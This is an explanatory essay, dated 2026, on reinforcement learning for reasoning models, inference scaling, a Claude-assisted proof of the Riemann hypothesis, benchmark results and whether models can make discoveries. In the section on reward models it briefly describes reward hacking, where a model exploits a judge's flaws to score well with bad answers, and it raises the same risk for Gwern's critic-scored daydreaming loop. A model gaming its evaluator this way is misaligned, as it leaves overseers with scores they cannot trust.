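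On more ordinary tasks, the results are mixed. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training on mathematics usually raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially on mathematics problems. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the base model rarely solved, training raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues also sorted solutions by their basic approach. The trained model used an average of 2.66 approaches per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model, but 12.7% of its answers took an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that an approach is new, because an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

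Other recent papers still support Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a trained model beat its base model with up to 16 attempts but lost to it with 64, though the test had only 30 problems. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) accepts that sharpening dominates and proposes limiting it by training models to succeed within *k* attempts.

Yue and colleagues appear to be right about what standard training does to small models, particularly in mathematics. Their broader claim that the base model sets an upper bound on what the trained model can solve looks wrong, since trained models have solved problems that their starting models failed in hundreds or thousands of attempts. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, so they provide little evidence about what the largest training runs can achieve.

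Sharpening can also matter more than its name suggests. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps, and a model gets each one right half the time. It will find the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability to 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time. Whether the model already had the ability is a matter of degree, and Yue and colleagues concede that random typing would solve any problem given an astronomical number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero could have played a brilliant game by luck before any training, but it became superhuman because each improvement made slightly better play common enough to learn from.

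### Longer reasoning, more attempts and voting

A trained model can also do better with more inference compute. The model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, so a longer chain of thought lets it do more before answering. The extra tokens also let it correct a mistake by starting again.

A developer can also sample many answers to a question and choose the most common one. With 16 answers per question, this kind of voting raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME from 77.9% to 86.7%. As with a human crowd, voting fails when the most common answer is wrong.

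If a program can check the answers, a model can make many attempts and needs only one to be correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model up to 250 attempts at each programming task in SWE-bench Lite. The share it solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Without tests to identify a working program, a user would have no easy way to choose among the 250 candidates.

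The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 how much of the progress came from training and how much from longer thinking. In an early comparison of a reasoning model with its base model, reinforcement learning improved the answers somewhat even with chains of thought of the same length. It contributed much more by letting the model make good use of chains about 30 times as long. Ord puts the early reinforcement learning at about 1% of the cost of training, but chains 30 times as long make every answer about 30 times as expensive.

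Ord then compared the gains from scaling inference and reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. One reason for the smaller gain is that a model may generate thousands of tokens and receive only a signal of whether its answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as training a model to predict text.

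While reinforcement learning used far less compute than pretraining, developers could scale it up without adding much to the total compute for training. A chart from xAI suggested that the two used about equal compute for its model Grok 4 in July 2025. From that point, ten times as much reinforcement learning multiplies the compute for the whole training run by 5.5. Ord estimates that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining compute, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase before further scaling required too much compute. After that, developers would depend mainly on inference compute, which he describes as giving a model more time rather than more intelligence.

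These figures are rough because Ord read the slopes off company charts, some without numbers on the horizontal axis, and relied heavily on a single contest. He also assumed that methods stay the same, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that developers waste much of their reinforcement learning on problems a model can already solve. Ord's distinction between time and intelligence still matters, because superhuman reasoning means beating experts who also have plenty of time.

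### When no program can check the answer

*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works only where a program can check the result, mainly in mathematics and programming. For other tasks, developers often use a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers a judge would prefer. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared.

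A model can learn to exploit the flaws of such a judge and earn high scores with bad answers, which researchers call reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use reward models for reasoning tasks. For general questions, it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. Even without reward hacking, a judge that can't tell a brilliant legal or philosophical argument from a merely clever one can't reward the model for finding the brilliant one. In such fields, the judge's ability may limit the model to about the same level as human examples would.

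In the experimental sciences, researchers can check an answer by experiment, but this is slow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed 5.3 million attempts during training. If each had required a week in a laboratory, 1,000 laboratories would have needed about a century.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Rich Sutton still expect AI to advance by learning from results. In a 2025 essay, they predicted an "era of experience" in which agents learn mostly by acting in the world over long periods. They want the rewards to come from measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, rather than from a person's opinion of a plan. Yue and colleagues also hope that agents with continuing feedback from their environment could find reasoning that pretraining did not supply.

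Ben Turtel argues that superintelligence requires this kind of learning. Teaching a machine everything people know might produce human-level intelligence, he writes, but a superintelligence has to learn things that people don't know and so can't teach. It must therefore try new strategies and test them in the real world, even when no human could recognise them as correct. A reader replied that different minds draw different insights from the same data, and that nobody has yet combined all existing data in every useful way. Simulations based on known physics and chemistry might also replace some experiments. The reader's point is a good reason to think that a model could go somewhat beyond us without new experiments. Turtel's argument is stronger for questions that existing data leave open, since even a perfect reasoner would need new evidence to tell which of the remaining answers is true.

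### Does this count as scale alone?

If scale means only larger pretraining runs, none of these gains count as scale alone. A looser definition also includes longer chains of thought, more attempts and more reinforcement learning of the same kind. But rewarding results instead of predicting text was a change of method, and so were the targeted lessons that Cai and colleagues used to reach new problems. Developers also need problems with checkable answers that are hard enough to teach the model something. More computing power can help generate such problems in mathematics and programming, but it can't make a clinical trial finish sooner.

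## Have language models already reasoned beyond the best human experts?

In mathematics, a language model working with a human expert has almost certainly reasoned beyond the best human experts. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The problem had been open since 1859, and repeated computer checks of the proof have found no error. It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to Claude, and the evidence from other kinds of research is much less impressive.

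### What the Riemann hypothesis states

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, are whole numbers above 1 that divide evenly only by 1 and themselves. They become rarer as numbers get larger. In 1896 mathematicians proved that a formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, but the true count is sometimes above the estimate and sometimes below it. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how much the two can differ, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains.

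Bernhard Riemann connected this question to the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and which mathematicians extend to values of *s* where the sum itself makes no sense. The inputs are complex numbers, which have two parts and can be drawn as points on a plane. The inputs where the function equals zero determine how the primes stray from the estimate. Some of these zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others lie on a single vertical line, where the first part of the number is exactly one half.

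If this is true, the number of primes stays about as close to the estimate as it can. There are roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the best version of the estimate would be off by at most about 1.1 million. Checking zeros one by one can't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported in 2021 that trillions of them lie on the line, but a single exception further up would refute the hypothesis.

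### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge announced the result in a four-page note on his website. According to Hindustan Times, he started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting that resembles whole-number arithmetic. Stepanov's method limits the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, *N* is at most *d*/*m*. Testing for repeated zeros requires derivatives, a tool from calculus, and whole numbers don't have derivatives.

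Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since laid out the core argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of its central ideas is to construct mathematical objects so highly divisible that this conflicts with a limit on their size. A simple version of this conflict occurs in ordinary arithmetic, where a positive whole number divisible by both 2^10 and 3^10 can't be smaller than 6^10, or about 60 million. The real argument also draws on elliptic curves and several other areas that seem to have little to do with counting primes.

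Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He credits Claude with crucial steps after that. The most specific is Claude's suggestion to set the length of the chain of theta lifts to the square root of *X*, a quantity in the argument, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted in a footnote that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. He warned that his own summary of them might make no sense.

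Few users could have given Claude this much help. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that Alpöge has a doctorate from Princeton, won the prize for America's top young mathematics researcher, and said after his first degree that his dream was to solve this problem. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a newspaper report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

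Nearly everything known about who did what comes from Alpöge. He works for the company that makes Claude, and he published the day after the company went public. He called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading of it is false. His employment is a reason for some caution about his account of Claude's share, but it doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

### Certifying 17 million lines in a day

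Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code rather than an ordinary mathematical paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows from basic axioms. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, the kernel follows rigid rules and has nothing in common with the statistical methods of a language model, so this is not a case of one AI checking another's work.

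A passing check shows only that the code proves whatever statement it contains. People still have to make sure that the statement is the famous problem. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
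2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and all of them obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools compared the theorem in his code with Mathlib's statement and found that they were identical.
4. Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The number of checkers matters because Lean has had bugs. In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits showed in a blog post, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, that one bug let a bogus few-line proof of the theorem pass as valid. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it. Separately written checkers are unlikely to share such a bug. Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof have also been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to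 accept a false proof. The verifiers ran their checks on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered.

The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a wider family of functions. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating considers the generalized version "vastly more important". On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, published two shorter proofs of the same results, including the generalized version. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Rubinstein finished checking the 76,000-line proof a day later and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and Andrew Sutherland of MIT also reported favourable results.

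### Correct but not yet understood

Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who took part in the verification, as saying that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Rubinstein has published a 265-page account of the ideas, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems, but some intermediate results still lack a readable proof. Other attempts to translate the code into ordinary mathematics run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI did much of that work too, and no independent human review of it was complete at the end of November. Alpöge had said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, and many news reports repeated the figure, but he later said he had been joking and apologised.

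Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. But that lack of understanding helps in judging whether a machine has reasoned beyond people, because it means Claude wasn't just writing down an argument that someone already had in mind.

Nobody can say yet how original the argument is. Terence Tao, widely regarded as the world's leading mathematician, said in March that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. OpenAI had already announced in October that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. Keating found in that proof many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression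 of Alpöge and Claude's proof was of "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to tell how much of it is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. Even if every technique turns out to be old, Claude will have helped combine them in a way that no expert had managed, which is a superhuman result but less radical than inventing new concepts.

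The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. As of early December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The institute has to decide who deserves credit, so its decision may be weak evidence of how well Claude reasons.

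A rival proof could matter more for this question. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered the draft credible and without major gaps. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* says Vakil has since reported that several people, using AI, identified possible problems in the proof.

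If Masullo can repair the draft, one of the best human experts will have proved the Riemann hypothesis at almost the same time as Alpöge and Claude, and it will no longer be an example of a conclusion that such experts fail to reach with ample time. Alpöge and Claude's work would then be remarkable mainly for its speed, since the steps in Alpöge's timeline all date from October and November. People also tried less hard than the problem's 167 years suggest. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that many experts spent little time on it directly because they saw no clear path. But generations of leading mathematicians did try and fail, and unless a human proof survives checking, Alpöge and Claude's work is the clearest known case of reasoning with a language model that went beyond what the best experts could do without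 one.

### An August result with almost no mathematical guidance

Three months earlier, Claude had produced a smaller result with much less expert help. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on Riemann's line. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised this bound to 67.2%.

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, each working on part of the task. They wrote hundreds of small programs, ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros of the zeta function, and reviewed one another's work. Sumner contributed little except messages such as "keep going". The two sessions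 used 31 million output tokens.

The new bound came from combining several lines of published research. In outline, Claude studied a quadratic form, an expression built from products of two variables. The form *x*² − *y*², for example, is positive in the *x* direction and negative in the *y* direction. In Claude's much larger form, zeros on the line gave rise to positive directions and zeros off the line to negative ones. Claude then used an inequality that limits the number of directions by means of two totals. An elementary inequality of this kind applies to numbers λ₁, λ₂, …, the strengths of the form in its separate directions. If their sum is positive, then

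number of positive directions ≥ (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If the strengths are 3, 2, 2 and −1, their sum is 6 and the sum of their squares is 18, so at least 6²/18 = 2 of them must be positive (in fact, 3 are). Such an inequality is useful because mathematicians can calculate these totals from the primes without locating any zeros.

Claude had subagents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and search 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, then studied the argument and confirmed it was correct. Claude and another staff member turned it into a Lean proof. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice.

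The bound did not bring a proof of the hypothesis any closer, as Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed at the time. Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to one. Even a bound of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because the infinitely many zeros could still include exceptions too rare to lower the percentage.

The August result, though, is in one way better evidence of what a model can do by itself than the November proof is. A human chose the problem and insisted on a second attempt, but Claude made the mathematical choices. Goldston had co-written some of the research that Claude combined, so Claude combined it before the people who knew it best did. Some of that research was recent, however, and they might have combined it themselves within a few years.

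### How models do on fixed sets of problems

Unlike announcements of solved problems, a benchmark shows how often a model fails, because the questions are fixed in advance and failures count toward the score.

FrontierMath is a math benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026 and then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from different versions of the set because Epoch had found errors in many FrontierMath problems, but the corrections can't explain a rise of that size.

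Even a perfect score on Tier 4 would not show reasoning beyond the best experts, because the graders must already have the answers. But it would show unusual breadth, since the problems come from many specialities and probably no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them.

AI scored far lower on the FrontierMath Erdős problems, which go back to the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In a run with a fixed budget, it solved only 2 of 68, though it might have solved more with a larger one. That result helps put the year's successes in proportion. In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, but a list of successes doesn't show what share of attempts failed.

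ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something closer to learning on the spot by putting a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules. People can solve all the environments, but the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. On 3 September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

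The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare models. The higher score is a fair measure of the whole system, which combines the same model with software that suits it. Neither score is evidence of superhuman reasoning, because ordinary people can solve these puzzles. The 37-point gap also shows that such scores can depend on the software as well as the network.

### Research that no program can check

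Most research has no equivalent of Lean. A scientist has to decide which question is worth asking, whether an experiment answers it and whether the result is interesting. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do this kind of work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both projects. When the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

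Two projects are a small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. The judges had also written papers on the same questions, which may have made them stricter. Still, the result contrasts sharply with mathematics. The agents could write and run the code, which a computer can test, but fell short on the whole project, which people had to judge.

OpenAI's data on its own research work may fit this pattern. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam interprets the company's results on real research tasks as flat, although benchmark scores rose steeply over the same period. Naam is an outsider to the company, and he wrote in September, before the Riemann proof. His reading suggests that gains on tests with clear answers have not fully carried over to research, but it doesn't show that models can't do such work.

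The article in Understanding AI raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Models might then solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. There is good reason to expect some of this unevenness. Mathematics suits training on checkable answers, and a proof checker can reject every false step while a model works, whereas mistakes in a wedding plan often go unnoticed until the day.

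Bridson expects the effects to spread well beyond mathematics, which he compares to a canary in a coal mine. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* reports his view that people should no longer underestimate the raw intellectual ability of AI systems relative to humans. Yudkowsky also used the canary comparison, and wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result to watch for.

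Forecasters have a poor record of predicting the limits of language models. Shortly before the proof, Tao speculated that humans and AI together might solve the problem by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave a 10% probability that any further Millennium Prize problem, of which the Riemann hypothesis is one, would be solved by the end of 2026. These errors are a reason to doubt claims that models will never do good open-ended research. But they concern mathematics, where results are easiest to check, so they are only modest evidence about fields where checking is hard. A model that reliably outdid the best experts in designing experiments or settling legal arguments would be much better evidence of general superhuman reasoning, but so far nobody has shown one.

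### How much credit does scale deserve?

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the Riemann proof came from scale. Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of Claude he had used, and later reports say only that it was an internal one. Anthropic described the August model only as an unreleased research version. Outsiders don't know these models' size, training data or amount of reinforcement learning, so they can't separate the effect of a larger pretraining run from that of better training methods.

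Inference compute certainly helped, though using more of it counts as scaling only in a loose sense. The August result alone took 31 million tokens, and Globes cites estimates that AI companies spend tens of millions of dollars on computing for problems of this kind.

To measure Claude's own contribution, somebody would have to give it the Riemann hypothesis without Alpöge's choice of approach. Sumner came close to this in August, giving Claude plenty of encouragement but no mathematical direction. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis and found the new bound instead. By November it had an expert partner and may also have been a stronger model, so we can't tell from the two attempts which of these made the difference.

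## Does holding many people's knowledge let one model discover what none of them knew?

Holding many people's knowledge has already let one model discover something in mathematics that none of them knew. Claude found its August 2026 bound on the zeros of the zeta function by combining results that several mathematicians had published separately.

Successes like this support the idea that a language model is a collective intelligence built from text. Nearly everyone agrees that a model owes most of its ability to the millions of people who wrote its training text, but they disagree about whether it is a new mind that draws on everyone's knowledge or only a way to access what people wrote, like a library with a good search desk. A library can hold every fact needed for a discovery without making it, so if the comparison is right, discoveries should come from a model's users rather than from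 the model.

### Human intelligence is borrowed too

Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that people borrow most of their intelligence too, whereas the library comparison implies that real minds think for themselves. Very few of us could invent number words, but children who grow up with them learn them easily, and people without them struggle to keep track of exact quantities. A vocabulary contains thousands of ideas like this that earlier speakers worked out, and they are much easier to learn than to reinvent. On this account, a network that has to predict text well learns these ideas too, along with much of the structure of the world they describe.

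Lupyan and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from people. Deaf children who grow up without a sign language have trouble with spatial reasoning and with working out what others are thinking. People also get worse at learning rules when experimenters interfere with their use of language. But brain scans show that the regions that process sentences stay inactive while people do arithmetic, which some neuroscientists take as a sign that thought doesn't depend on language. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language can help build an ability that the brain later exercises elsewhere. The direct test for machines would compare networks trained on language with networks trained on everything but language. So far they have only predicted that networks without language would struggle with analogies and other distinctively human kinds of reasoning.

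If they are right, a model can depend on other people's ideas and still be a mind, since even Isaac Newton used numerals he didn't invent. But Newton also added to what he had learned, and the argument from language doesn't establish whether a model does.

### Models as a cultural technology

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for the library view in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They compare language models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. The price of wheat sums up what thousands of farmers, millers and bakers know about harvests and demand. None of them knows all of it, and people don't regard the market as a person. Similarly, they argue, a language model makes an incomplete but useful summary of a vast amount of writing and lets people rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly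 drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

An intelligent agent, by contrast, perceives a changing world, revises its beliefs as evidence comes in, and sets new goals for itself. Farrell and colleagues think models do none of this. In their view, a model has no conception of truth and merely samples text, and scaling won't change that. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi repeated the point in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), which calls it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

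This view still leaves room for discovery. A price contains information that no trader has, and Farrell and colleagues expect that models could reveal patterns "invisible to any particular human". They also suggest letting models with different perspectives debate one another. But they picture people using the model as a map and doing the exploring themselves.

The August result doesn't fit that picture well, because Claude did most of the exploring. It didn't set its own goal, so it still isn't an agent in their sense, but it did revise its conclusions in response to evidence. The claim that models merely sample text is also truer of pretraining than of reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which rewards a model for being right. What has held up better is their point that a model trained to match its text on average will be least reliable where it has little text to learn from,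 since there is no text about a discovery before someone makes it.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The classic example of a discovery made only by reading is the work of Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In 1986 he was looking at research on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes narrow so much that the skin turns white. Some papers reported that patients' blood was often unusually thick and that their platelets, the cells that form clots, clumped together too readily. Other papers reported that fish oil thins blood, reduces clumping and relaxes blood vessels. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other, and nobody had written that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson, who had no medical training, proposed it because he had read both sets of papers.

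A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in Raynaud's patients with no underlying disease, but not in those with one. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) credits this line of work with the idea that recombining published evidence can predict findings that experiments later confirm.

Swanson reasoned that if *A* changes *B*, and *B* is associated with the disease *C*, then *A* might treat *C*. But thick blood could be a by-product of Raynaud's rather than a cause, in which case thinning it wouldn't help, so someone still had to run the trial. In mathematics, a chain of valid steps is enough to prove the conclusion, so a model can establish a result without a laboratory.

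The averaging and expert selection described earlier couldn't have produced Swanson's idea about fish oil and Raynaud's, since no expert held it. Having access to both literatures isn't enough either. It is hard to find the two findings that belong together, because 100,000 published findings form about 5 billion possible pairs, and nearly all of them are useless.

### Patel's question

A language model has in effect read both literatures, and most of the others. Patel asked why models hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice that two findings about the same symptom together imply a cure. The economist Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025). He recalled his quip from 2023 that models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked for them.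 By 2025 Cowen was less sure, and Patel said he had yet to hear a good answer.

Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* offers two explanations. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so it can't learn from its own thoughts. Gwern compares it to a person with amnesia who can't form new memories, and knows of no such person who has produced a major new idea. A model also computes only when someone gives it a task, whereas people keep thinking in the background and sometimes get their best ideas in the shower.

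Gwern's remedy is a program that makes a model daydream:

1. It picks two items at random from a store of facts and ideas.
2. It asks a model to look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. It asks a second model, acting as a critic, to score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. It adds the best results to the store, where they can combine with everything else.

With the last step, the program can build combinations of three or four ideas from pairs, so it never has to search for them directly. Nearly all the work would still be wasted, and Gwern guesses that a useful answer might cost up to 20 times as much as it does now. The critic is the weak point. Gwern worries that a search like this could find flaws in the critic instead of good ideas, the same problem that reward hacking causes in training.

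The blogger Sean Goedecke suspected that models lacked nothing fundamental, but that nobody had yet built the right software around them. He thought arguments that they can't have new ideas tend to treat inspiration as supernatural. He also said that a need for physical experiments wouldn't explain why models had made so little progress in mathematics. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was more sceptical. According to Slashdot, he wrote in March 2025 that AI only fills in the blanks between existing facts, and that a real breakthrough requires it to question its training data.

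Wolf may be right about breakthroughs, but Swanson made a discovery by filling in a blank. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues more generally that recombination can be creative, because many discoveries join known facts in a way no one had recognised.

In mathematics, the 2026 results have made Patel's question out of date. The August bound and OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis both combined existing ideas. Goedecke's answer looks best so far. As far as outsiders can tell, Claude got the August result without updating its weights as it worked or daydreaming about random facts. Software that let it run a long, organised search was apparently enough. But Gwern was right about the waste, since hundreds of Claude's ideas failed first.

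Patel's example was a medical cure, but there is less evidence of models making discoveries in the experimental sciences. *EurekaBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can run long series of experiments and find a mechanism that explains the results, in areas such as plasma physics and the flow of ice shelves. It separately scores how accurately the mechanism predicts new data and whether a scientist could learn anything from it. The agents beat human scientists at prediction but fell well short of them on insight.

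### Inferring a fact that no document states

Swanson had to read both sets of papers and compare them. A model might also make such connections during training, without anyone putting the documents side by side. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by giving five famous cities meaningless names, so that Paris became "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 25,000 statements of distance or direction, for example that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. They left out every city within 2,000 km of the hidden one and added some noise, so that the model couldn't just match the distances to memorised figures.

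From one distance, you know only that the city lies on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and with a third you can tell which point is right. Together the statements imply that the city is Paris, though no single one does. After training, the researchers asked which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there. With no distances in its prompt and no chain of thought, GPT-3.5 gave the right answers much more often than it gave those same answers for the other hidden cities. In other tests, models used individual coin flips to work out how biased a coin was, or individual inputs and outputs to work out which function a program computed.

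The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, although GPT-4 did better on every task that both attempted. The test also made the task easier by giving the model about 5,000 statements on each city, and its earlier training had already covered Paris extensively. Swanson had only a few dozen relevant papers, and his conclusion wasn't an idea he already knew. The experiment shows that training can connect scattered evidence to a familiar idea, which is easier than arriving at an unfamiliar one.

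Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 of the statements directly into the prompt, and GPT-3.5 did worse. But they didn't let it reason step by step, which seems to matter a great deal. In Abreu and colleagues' fictional world, a model was much better at combining two experts' facts when it could first write down the fact that linked them. Pooled knowledge probably helps discovery most when a model looks up the pieces and reasons about them explicitly, as Claude did in August.

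### Models trained only on old text

Past discoveries are convenient for testing models because we know the answers, but the models have learned those answers too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two competing explanations reinterpreted the evidence in a new way. One pair set Einstein against Hendrik Lorentz, who had explained the same observations with an invisible aether. Another set dark energy against the suggestion that grey dust makes distant supernovae look faint. Across three historical cases and two invented ones, the model chose correctly 87% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the names with meaningless ones, it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

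They conclude that the model seemed to recall the answers rather than judge the explanations. Five cases and one fairly small model are too little evidence to settle this. The model also picked Einstein every time, even when the names were changed, so it may have recognised the physics despite the disguise. *Reconstruction* (2026) depends on a similar disguise. It gives a model an anonymised list of the earlier work behind a published paper and checks whether the model can come up with the paper's idea. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date isn't reliable either, especially when the later knowledge is only indirectly related to the question.

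A cleaner solution is to train a new model on only old text. *Introducing talkie* recounts that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would be a good test of pooled knowledge because some of the pieces already existed in separate fields. Riemann's geometry of curved spaces had been in print for decades, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein didn't know the geometry well until 1912, when his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to it. The model would already have the geometry in its training data, but it would still have to come up with the idea that gravity is connected to geometry.

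Talkie, one of the largest models of this kind, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text with a cut-off of 1930. Its developers suggest testing such models on later inventions, including Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a smaller model trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913.

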